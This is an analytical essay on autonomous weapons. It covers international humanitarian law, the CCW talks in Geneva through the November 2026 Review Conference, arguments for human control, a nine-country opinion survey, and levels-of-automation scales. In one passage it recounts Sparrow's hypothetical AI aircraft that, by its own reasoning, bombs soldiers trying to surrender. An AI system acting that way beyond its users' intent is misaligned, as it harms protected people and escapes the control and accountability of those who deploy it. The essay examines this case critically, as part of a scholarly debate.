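# Human control of autonomous weapons and whether a treaty can regulate it

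## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an artillery officer who wants to stop enemy tanks from using a road behind the front might launch a small armed aircraft. She first sets the stretch of road it may search, how long it may stay there, and the pattern its software should look for, roughly the outline and engine heat of a tank. Forty minutes after launch, a vehicle that fits the pattern comes out of a wood, and the aircraft dives on it. The officer intended to destroy tanks, but she did not choose this one or know it was there, and nobody approved this particular strike.

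The example is invented, but autonomous weapons usually work this way. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN*, wrote that the software takes input from cameras, radar or heat sensors, finds something that counts as a target, and fires without an operator's approval or review. The set of sensor characteristics that triggers the attack is called the weapon's target profile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the user will therefore probably not know whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Most of the argument about these weapons concerns the gap between what the user decides and what the weapon then does.

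The definition depends on a weapon's function, so its appearance doesn't show whether it is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone can have the same wings, camera and warhead as the officer's aircraft, but a pilot watches the video, chooses the target and gives the order to fire. The same aircraft can count as autonomous in one attack and not in another, depending on the mode its crew selects. Some autonomous weapons don't use artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news channel Anews pointed out. For example, a missile that homes in on any radar of a certain frequency picks its own target with fairly simple electronics.

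An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human, who formally decides. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites a Guardian report that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer gives the decision little thought.

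It is hard to know how common autonomous attacks already are because, as Anews cautioned, public information often does not show how far a human took part in a particular attack. Activists say armies have used drones able to strike on their own in some instances, though not widely, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

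### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, regardless of which side is in the right. The states in the Geneva talks agree that it applies to autonomous weapons. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out IHL's rules on attacks more fully than any other treaty. States that never joined the protocol, including the United States, accept the core rules as customary law.

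Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An officer may attack a tank but not the farm tractor behind it, even if their engines give off similar heat. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so correctly recognising a uniform is not enough to establish that the person wearing it is a lawful target.

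Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. A commander may not launch an attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates, and there is no formula for comparing the two. She may attack a single tank on an empty road, but destroying the same tank would probably be unlawful if it stood against the wall of a full clinic.

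Precautions in attack are duties of care that bind those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An officer who knows that villagers take the road to market in the morning should send the aircraft at night. If a column of refugees turns onto the road while the aircraft is searching, she should call it back, provided she can still see the road and contact the aircraft.

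Autonomy makes some of these rules harder to follow than others. Telling a tank from a tractor is partly object recognition, which a sensor may do well. Proportionality and precautions depend much more on what surrounds the target at the moment of the strike, which the officer may not know when she launches and the aircraft may be unable to assess. The ICRC's warning, as Anews reported it, concerns this difficulty of predicting and limiting a weapon's effects. Russia, the United States and Israel reply that the technology can also make attacks more accurate, according to an expert quoted in *Машинальный ответ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Whether the existing rules are enough is a separate dispute.

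### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main convention and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. The five existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among other things. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, and states could choose not to accept it.

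That option has not made agreement easy, because the 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that every other state supports. The rule also applies to procedure, so one objection can delay an agenda or exclude observers from meetings.

The CCW's defenders value it because it keeps the military powers in the talks. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best possible platform for the subject, and the United Kingdom called it "uniquely suited" to the work. The drawback is that it produces little, and slowly. Antena 3 cites a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The fifth protocol is more recent than that, but it deals with clearing up munitions after the fighting.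 Governments that lost patience made treaties outside the CCW, on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. No single state can veto a treaty of that kind, but the states that would have vetoed it mostly do not join.

### From the first talks to an agreed text

In 2013 the parties decided to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one about every five years) set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. All parties may attend the group's meetings, where they also decide by consensus.

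In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles drawn up by the group. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. Another is that the interaction between human and machine should ensure compliance with the law. The principles are not legally binding, and a government could accept all eleven without committing itself to give the officer with the aircraft any particular task.

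In 2021 the group could not agree on any substantive conclusions, and that December the Sixth Review Conference failed to open negotiations, although 40 countries had called for new law. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The conference instead adopted a mandate, reprinted by the United Nations (2022), to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got ten days in 2022 for this.

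In 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". Diplomats use "instrument" as a neutral word for a document that may or may not turn out to be a treaty. It was the group's first three-year mandate, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal session on a draft proposed by In den Bosch, which became known as the rolling text. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026 it adopted the resulting set of non-binding elements by consensus, including a description of LAWS and a requirement of human judgement and control.

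Few delegations got what they had hoped for. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had weakened widely supported provisions. Austria told the September meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", but in the same statement asked for it to become the basis of a negotiation.

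In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Every UN member sits on the committee, and none has a veto. The resolution was backed by 163 states, while five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China, according to the Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. When the Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the text. The United States and Israel had joined them by 2026, though the earlier resolution was easier to support, since it led only to a two-day meeting in New York.

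### The Review Conference of November 2026

For the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) sets out the terms. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. An expert group open to all would negotiate in three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven wanted the negotiators to start from the September set of elements and proposed no prohibitions of their own.

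The number of states in favour depends on how support is defined. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke for a treaty during the conference itself. Løvold's figure of 130 includes every country that has signalled support for a treaty. By any of these counts, the supporters could have won a vote if the CCW held votes.

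Press accounts agree that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding negotiations. Russia held that existing law applies in full and needs no adaptation, while the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. The accounts differ on other states. Kommersant listed the United Kingdom, Türkiye, South Korea and Japan as sceptics. The Guardian's report, in the version Antena 3 carried, added France and Germany to the states preferring a non-binding text. But it described European and NATO states in general, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or open to one. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. These reports are easier to reconcile if some governments were open to a protocol at some point but unwilling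 to start negotiating one now.

Russia also fought over procedure, objecting on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. This blocked the agenda and moved the discussion behind closed doors. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, whereas the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Because of the disputes, the conference never formally reviewed the convention and its protocols, which is the purpose of such conferences. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called that "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

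The delegates finished at about five o'clock on the Saturday morning, and the seven states did not get their mandate. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni. The GGE's task is instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to a Guardian passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The group has 2027 and 2028 for the work. The instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

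The new mandate is a clear retreat from the proposal of the seven, because it allows twice the time, makes no commitment to a treaty, and does not promise a draft protocol at the end. It looks better when compared with the older mandates. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", but applied it to "possible measures". In 2023 the object was the elements of an instrument, and now it is the instrument itself. Nakamitsu therefore had some grounds for saying that the path to a binding text is "still open; it's not closed". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

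Fihn's doubt seems well founded as far as legal form goes. The consensus rule still applies, and a government that would not negotiate a treaty in 2026 can decline to turn the result into one in 2028. The work on the wording could still matter, because supporters of a treaty could take an agreed text to another forum. Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as a place to launch negotiations if the CCW failed.

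The experts can leave the legal form of the instrument until 2028, but to write it they must decide what relationship between the human and the weapon it should specify. They must settle whether it is enough for the officer to set the road, the time and the pattern, or whether someone must see the tank before the aircraft dives. The instrument is also supposed to outlast the drones of 2026, and it is unclear whether any answer can hold for weapons that nobody has built.

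## Why a human should decide, and whether existing law already requires it

Even the governments that oppose a treaty accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. In the United Nations transcript of September 2026, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law, and the United States praised the experts for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary. But governments and scholars give different reasons for wanting a human to decide, and how much control is enough depends on the reason. Better software will remove the worry that software confuses tractors with tanks, but it may do little to satisfy someone who thinks that a person must answer for every killing, or that no machine should choose whom to kill.

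### Who weighs the civilian harm

The legal argument begins with the GGE's 2019 conclusion, agreed by states, that the obligations of IHL fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

The next premise is that only someone who bears the legal duty can judge whether an attack is proportionate. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. A computer may be able to estimate how many people a blast will kill, but it has no legal duties, and nobody can call on it to justify how many deaths destroying a tank is worth. If the premise is right, then when an autonomous weapon strikes in circumstances that nobody with that duty has evaluated, the attack lacks a judgment the law requires.

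Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, developed a version of this argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared the decision to kill with a criminal trial, where we would not accept a verdict from an automatic process however often it was right. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office raised a similar doubt about whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

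The United States accepts the premise that the duties belong to people but draws the opposite conclusion, that the weapon doesn't need to make any legal determination because the commander makes it when she decides to launch. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General explains this position and summarises draft articles it had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under these articles, a commander must not use an autonomous weapon if she has assessed that the civilian harm will be excessive. She may rely on its autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether her reliance is lawful can depend on how well she can expect the function to perform, what alternatives she has, and how urgent the situation is.

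In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, suggested that a commander could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, since armies already use standard methods to estimate such harm before a strike. The weapon would not fire if the expected harm exceeded that limit. On this view, the officer who sends her aircraft over an empty road at night has already weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

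But she based her judgment on what she expected the road to be like. Forty minutes later, the tank may be next to a clinic. A preset limit helps only if the aircraft can recognise the clinic and estimate how many people are inside. The military advantage can change as well. If the tank's army has started to withdraw under a ceasefire, destroying the tank may offer no advantage, and the aircraft's sensors will not detect the change.

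Much depends on what counts as one attack. If the launch is the attack, the officer must make one evaluation, but if each dive is an attack, she must make one for each. The distinction hardly matters for a single aircraft that searches one road for an hour. It matters a great deal if she releases two hundred aircraft over a province for a week, because she can't have had any particular circumstances in mind when she weighed the harm. The legal argument is therefore a good reason to keep a weapon's use close to the circumstances its user has evaluated, but it does not establish that somebody must approve every strike.

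### Who answers for an unlawful strike

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The attack results from the system's reasoning, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not from a malfunction. A pilot who did this would be a war criminal, and Sparrow asked whom we could blame when there is no pilot.

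He took it as a condition of fighting justly that we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in a war. He then went through the candidates:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrongly. If it learns from experience, they also could not have foreseen what it would do.
- The commanding officer sent the aircraft, but if it really decides for itself, her orders do not determine whom it attacks. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame her for a choice she didn't make and couldn't control.
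- The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nothing we did to it would amount to punishment.

Since nobody is left to hold responsible, Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) made a similar argument at a CCW meeting in Geneva, saying that in most circumstances operators, programmers and manufacturers would all escape legal responsibility for unlawful harm. Human Rights Watch (2025) added that losing accountability would remove a deterrent to later violations as well as a means of retribution.

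The usual answer is command responsibility. A commander is criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine doesn't transfer neatly to weapons, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. But a commander is also responsible for her own actions. If she knows that the aircraft cannot recognise a surrender and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, she does wrong by launching it. Schmitt relied on this point, since some human always decides to use the weapon and a court can judge that decision.

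The American draft articles would prohibit states from designing autonomous weapons to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. This is stricter than one might expect from an opponent of new law. It is close to Sparrow's condition, but the United States, unlike Sparrow, expects ordinary autonomous weapons to meet it.

A state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when no one can identify a guilty individual. The United States holds that this includes their use of autonomous weapons. It also expects such weapons to improve accountability in one respect, because they can automatically log what happened.

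None of this covers a careful officer whose well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness, so she is probably not guilty of one. Her state may owe compensation, but victims seldom have a court where they can claim it, and paying it doesn't condemn anyone. Even if a log records exactly what the weapon did, it may not show that a person was at fault.

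However, the same is true when a guided bomb's steering jams and the bomb lands on a house. We call that an accident, and few people conclude that guided bombs are unjust. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also objected that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians, when there are other ways to hold armies to account.

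Sparrow's argument is strongest against the machine he described, which acts for its own reasons. The officer's aircraft compares outlines and engine heat, and when it hits the wrong thing, someone can often be blamed for choosing the wrong place or skipping a test. The responsibility gap arises with weapons whose behaviour a competent user cannot foresee. That is a serious objection to those weapons, but some autonomous weapons are quite predictable. Having a person approve each strike would not always help, because she can fairly be blamed only if she had a real chance of noticing the mistake.

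### Death by a machine's choice

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known version of the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. In his view, a human should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost.

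The argument starts from the claim that anyone who kills a person, even an enemy soldier killed lawfully, must recognise what they are taking. That requires understanding what death is and being able to hold back. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile can do neither, so it treats the person as an object and wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. Asaro reached a similar conclusion from human rights law, arguing that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in the particular case.

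Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't grasp anything either. Gunners fire at map coordinates many kilometres away and never see the people they kill. Mines can lie in the ground for years and explode under whoever steps on them. Many people die in war without anyone having considered them individually, and a soldier killed by shellfire is hardly treated with more respect than one killed by an autonomous drone.

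Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the shell does not select anyone. The gunners or their commander decided to hit whoever was at those coordinates, and could have decided otherwise. The mine is a harder comparison for both sides. Its victim triggers it without any human choosing him, so it does look like a crude autonomous weapon. But most states have banned antipersonnel mines, so a critic can't treat them as a practice that everyone accepts. Still, states banned them mainly because they killed and maimed so many civilians, often long after the war, and not because of the indignity of dying by a mechanism.

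The critics can also reply that the officer did decide that tanks on this road would be destroyed, and she knew that tanks have crews. Her decision was less specific than a sniper's but perhaps not much less specific than a gunner's. If that is right, the difference is one of degree, and defenders of the dignity argument have to say how specific a decision must be. The argument is most persuasive against a weapon whose target profile describes human beings, for instance by body heat and gait. The ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting this type of weapon in a working paper that August. The argument gives little reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

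### A machine that obeys the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the opposing case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers shoot too early because they are afraid of being killed, and some take revenge after losing friends. People under stress also tend to see what they expect to see. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait until a suspected fighter had clearly shown hostile intent.

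Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, carried out for the US Army's medical command. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating them. He proposed building an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed use of force against the legal constraints and block it if it violated them. He did not expect robots to be perfect, but he thought they might behave better than humans, and he supported a moratorium until they did.

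The American government makes a similar but broader claim. Its 2024 submission said that combining several sensors could reduce mistakes about targets, and that commanders could show more "tactical patience", letting a situation develop before they strike. It warned that a ban on new smart weapons might leave armies using older ones that endanger civilians more. According to the United Nations, Russia told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2023 that autonomous weapons could be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors.

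These claims are about what the weapons could do, and none of the statements includes evidence from combat that civilians have fared better. Arkin's comparison is also partly unfair to humans. One alternative to an autonomous weapon is a frightened infantryman at a checkpoint, but another is a drone pilot who sits in a distant trailer, is in no danger, and can also wait. She is at a disadvantage when the enemy jams the radio link. Jamming is an important reason armies want autonomy, but it has nothing to do with emotions.

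Still, the case for human decisions should not rest on the weakness of today's machines, because technology improves. For that reason, CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from an American security think tank, dismissed arguments for a ban that rest on the current state of technology. Suppose, then, that a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers less often than trained infantry do.

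Part of the legal argument for human control would hold even if machines could identify targets perfectly. The law requires more than recognising a target, and a machine that identified every tank correctly could still destroy one beside a full clinic. A person would still have to weigh the harm, though they could do more of this in advance if the weapon reliably kept to the limits they set.

If autonomous weapons caused fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do, the responsibility argument would lose much of its force. It seems perverse to prefer a weapon that kills more innocent people because we can punish someone for it. But the argument would keep some force, because a weapon that is more accurate on average can still make rare mistakes that no soldier would make, such as attacking an ambulance in daylight, and there may be nobody to blame for them.

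If machines were more accurate than people, only the dignity argument would still fully hold, because it never depended on accuracy. Heyns wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that insisting on human decisions would then mean more civilians die so that combatants are not killed by a machine's choice. That is a much less comfortable position than claiming that robots cannot tell soldiers from farmers, though some people will accept it, as they accept other limits on how we may fight.

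### Whether existing law is enough

No rule of IHL states that a human must choose each target. The United States goes further and says that IHL does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets autonomously. It cites the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, which states have used for decades without legal controversy. In a 2025 submission, the United States added that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, so nobody should presume that a new technology needs permission. It also warned that "ill-conceived restrictions or vague new standards" could outlaw uses of AI that armies have long practised and hold back inventions that would save lives.

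Russia reaches the same conclusion. It told the September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. In 2024 it had written that states could deal with concerns by faithfully implementing existing law. It accepts a need for human control but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. In 2025 it wrote that a state can ensure control without controlling the weapon directly, for example by improving reliability. It also wrote that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon, and that control system could presumably be another machine.

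If each state may define human control for itself, requiring it would rule out very little. Suppose two armies buy the same aircraft. One has an officer confirm each target, while the other tests the software thoroughly and then lets the aircraft find and attack targets on its own. Both could claim to exercise control.

The American position differs from the Russian one. The draft articles show that the United States thinks the general rules need more detailed explanation for autonomous weapons. In 2024 it said that states should first clarify how the existing rules apply and what measures to take, and then see whether any gaps remain. In September 2026 it again asked for more work on both questions. It rejects deciding in advance that the result must be binding. Schmitt defended a similar course in 2013, as did Anderson and Waxman. Schmitt argued that a weapon which cannot tell soldiers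 from civilians is not unlawful in itself, because an army can use it where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert. Anderson and Waxman expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no clear point at which a ban could begin to apply. They wanted states to develop standards gradually through their own legal reviews and shared good practice.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but thinks it is too general to guide the people who build and use these weapons. It told the September meeting that the set of elements mostly restated general principles and rules, without the specific operational guidance they need. After the November conference, it again called for a binding instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the ICRC wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target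 people directly, and to restrict the rest.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all others. That October, he and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" in a joint appeal, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

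Most governments have voted for negotiations, but not all for the same reason. Austria told the September meeting that legal clarity was necessary to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which Russia's position would allow. Other governments want to close gaps in accountability, the chair of the talks, In den Bosch, told Reuters (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Brazil said that IHL already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and regretted that the experts had failed to recognise this. On Brazil's reading, at least part of a new treaty would only restate existing law.

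Despite their different votes, both sides think that the officer must obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They disagree about who decides what those rules require in each case. The duty to take "feasible precautions", for example, is a standard that someone has to interpret case by case, and at present each state does this for its own forces. The United States reasonably worries that a hastily written rule could forbid useful weapons. But the claim that existing law suffices is weak if it means that the law already settles how much a human must decide, since seven states that share this general approach saw a need to draft articles explaining it.

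The arguments for a human decision also differ in how much new law they require. The legal argument mostly requires states to apply the existing rules on proportionality and precautions more strictly, which the American approach could in principle achieve. On accountability, existing law already makes states responsible for what their forces do, although a treaty could assign individual duties more clearly. The dignity argument requires new law, because IHL permits a soldier to kill an enemy combatant with a shell that cannot recognise its target, and it has no settled rule that the combatant's death must result from a human choice about him.

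### Public conscience and a survey in nine countries

Some campaigners look for such a rule in the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899. It says that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific treaty covers a case. Common Dreams (2021) quoted Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch as saying that much opposition comes from "moral repulsion to the idea of machines making life-and-death decisions". She argued that a treaty would protect the principles in the clause. Russia answered in its 2024 submission that humanity and public conscience cannot be the sole and sufficient ground for restricting a weapon. The United States used the clause to argue the opposite, that using a technology which protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than refusing it.

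If public conscience matters, surveys of public opinion are useful. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026 with 9,000 respondents, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The three lethal ones were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

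Respondents in all nine countries rated the non-lethal uses above the lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous defence system lowest of the six uses. On average they did not firmly reject that system, since its mean rating fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (One passage of the paper wrongly gives the midpoint as 3.5.)

Jungherr and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. For each additional point on that scale, support for the six uses together was 0.45 points higher. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17. The survey also measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relation to support for the six uses together. It did predict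 lower support for the fully autonomous system in a separate analysis that the researchers had not planned beforehand, but a favourable view of AI was about four times as strong a predictor.

The same item came last in China and Taiwan as well, which is hard to explain if unease about autonomous killing is a Western or activist concern. But the results do not support the claim that public conscience condemns these weapons. The survey also covered only countries at some distance from the fighting, leaving out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, among others. The researchers present it as evidence only about the nine publics surveyed.

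The wording also matters. The question about autonomous weapons describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units" and doesn't mention civilians or mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. Each use had only one question, so the differences in responses between uses may also reflect details other than the degree of automation.

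An opinion poll cannot show whether a machine's choice wrongs the person it kills, or whether the officer has met her duty of precaution. The pollsters in this poll also did not ask what human involvement would have satisfied people. A respondent who rejected the autonomous system may have wanted someone to approve every strike, or may have been content with an officer who chose the road and the hours beforehand.

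## Levels of autonomy and the human in, on or out of the loop

The oldest way to define the role a person must play is by her position relative to the weapon's loop, the cycle in which it senses an object, decides whether it is a target, and fires. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, popularised three positions. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on her command. She is on the loop if the weapon does both by itself while she watches and can override it. She is out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input or interaction.

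The Pentagon issued a directive with its own terms in the same month, and Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the two sets of terms. The Pentagon called a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which made the three positions famous, did not classify weapons by the human's position alone. It wanted to ban what it called fully autonomous weapons, and it counted a supervised weapon among them only if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

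### Ten levels of automation

Engineers already had a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated vehicles that work under the sea, and described ten ways in which an operator and a computer could share the work. Later writers reworded the levels, which now usually run roughly as follows:

1. The human does everything.
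2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if she asks.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the human hears of it.
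10. The computer decides and acts without involving the human at all.

A human in the loop corresponds to levels 1 to 5, and a human on the loop to level 6 or perhaps 7.

A single number for autonomy poorly describes a machine that does some jobs alone and leaves others to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an operator who no longer steers has to watch a screen instead.

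### Five weapons to test the scales

Five weapons, most of them already in service for years, show how well these scales work.

- An anti-vehicle mine with a sensor fuze lies buried under a road. A vibration sensor wakes it when something heavy approaches, and a magnetic sensor sets off the charge when a large mass of steel passes overhead. Soldiers choose where to lay the mine and, with some types, how long it stays active. A heavy lorry may set it off as well as a tank.
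- A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, shoots at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, and its computer picks out those that behave like an incoming missile. In automatic mode the gun then fires by itself, at 50 or more rounds a second. The crew turns this mode on and can stop the gun.
- A loitering munition that homes on radar emissions, such as the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area for hours. It compares the signals it receives with a stored list of enemy radars and dives on a match. Its crew chooses the area and the list before launch. The receiver can locate a radar but cannot detect people standing beside it.
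- A small drone with terminal guidance has a pilot, who flies it by video link until she sees a vehicle and marks it on her screen. The software then looks for the marked vehicle in each new camera image and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone finishes the attack and the pilot can no longer call it off.
- A decision-support system sorts satellite images, intercepted calls and other data into a ranked list of proposed targets. An officer approves or rejects each one, and aircraft or artillery carry out the strikes.

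| Weapon | Position of the human | Level | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Out of the loop | 10 | Where it lies, sometimes for how long |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | On the loop | 6 or 7 | When to turn on automatic mode, whether to stop the gun |
| Radar-homing munition | Out of the loop | 10 | The area and the types of radar |
| Lock-on drone | In the loop until the link fails | 1 for choosing the target, 10 for the last stretch without a link | The particular vehicle |
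| Decision-support system | In the loop | 4 or 5 | Whether to approve each proposed target |

The mine shares the top level with the radar-homing munition, although its fuze is by far the simplest machine of the five. The scale measures how much happens without a person, not sophistication, and nobody chooses the driver whom the mine kills. But a treaty that banned everything at level 10 would also ban such mines, which the CCW already regulates by other means, because a magnetic sensor sets them off without a person's decision.

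The decision-support system has the opposite problem. Suppose one officer approves 240 targets in an eight-hour shift. She has two minutes for each, hardly enough to check where the data came from, and she may stop trying. She is still in the loop, because no strike happens without her command. Human Rights Watch quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, who wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Yet Human Rights Watch's own definition made an exception for weak supervision only when the human was on the loop, so the exception does not cover an officer in the loop who approves everything.

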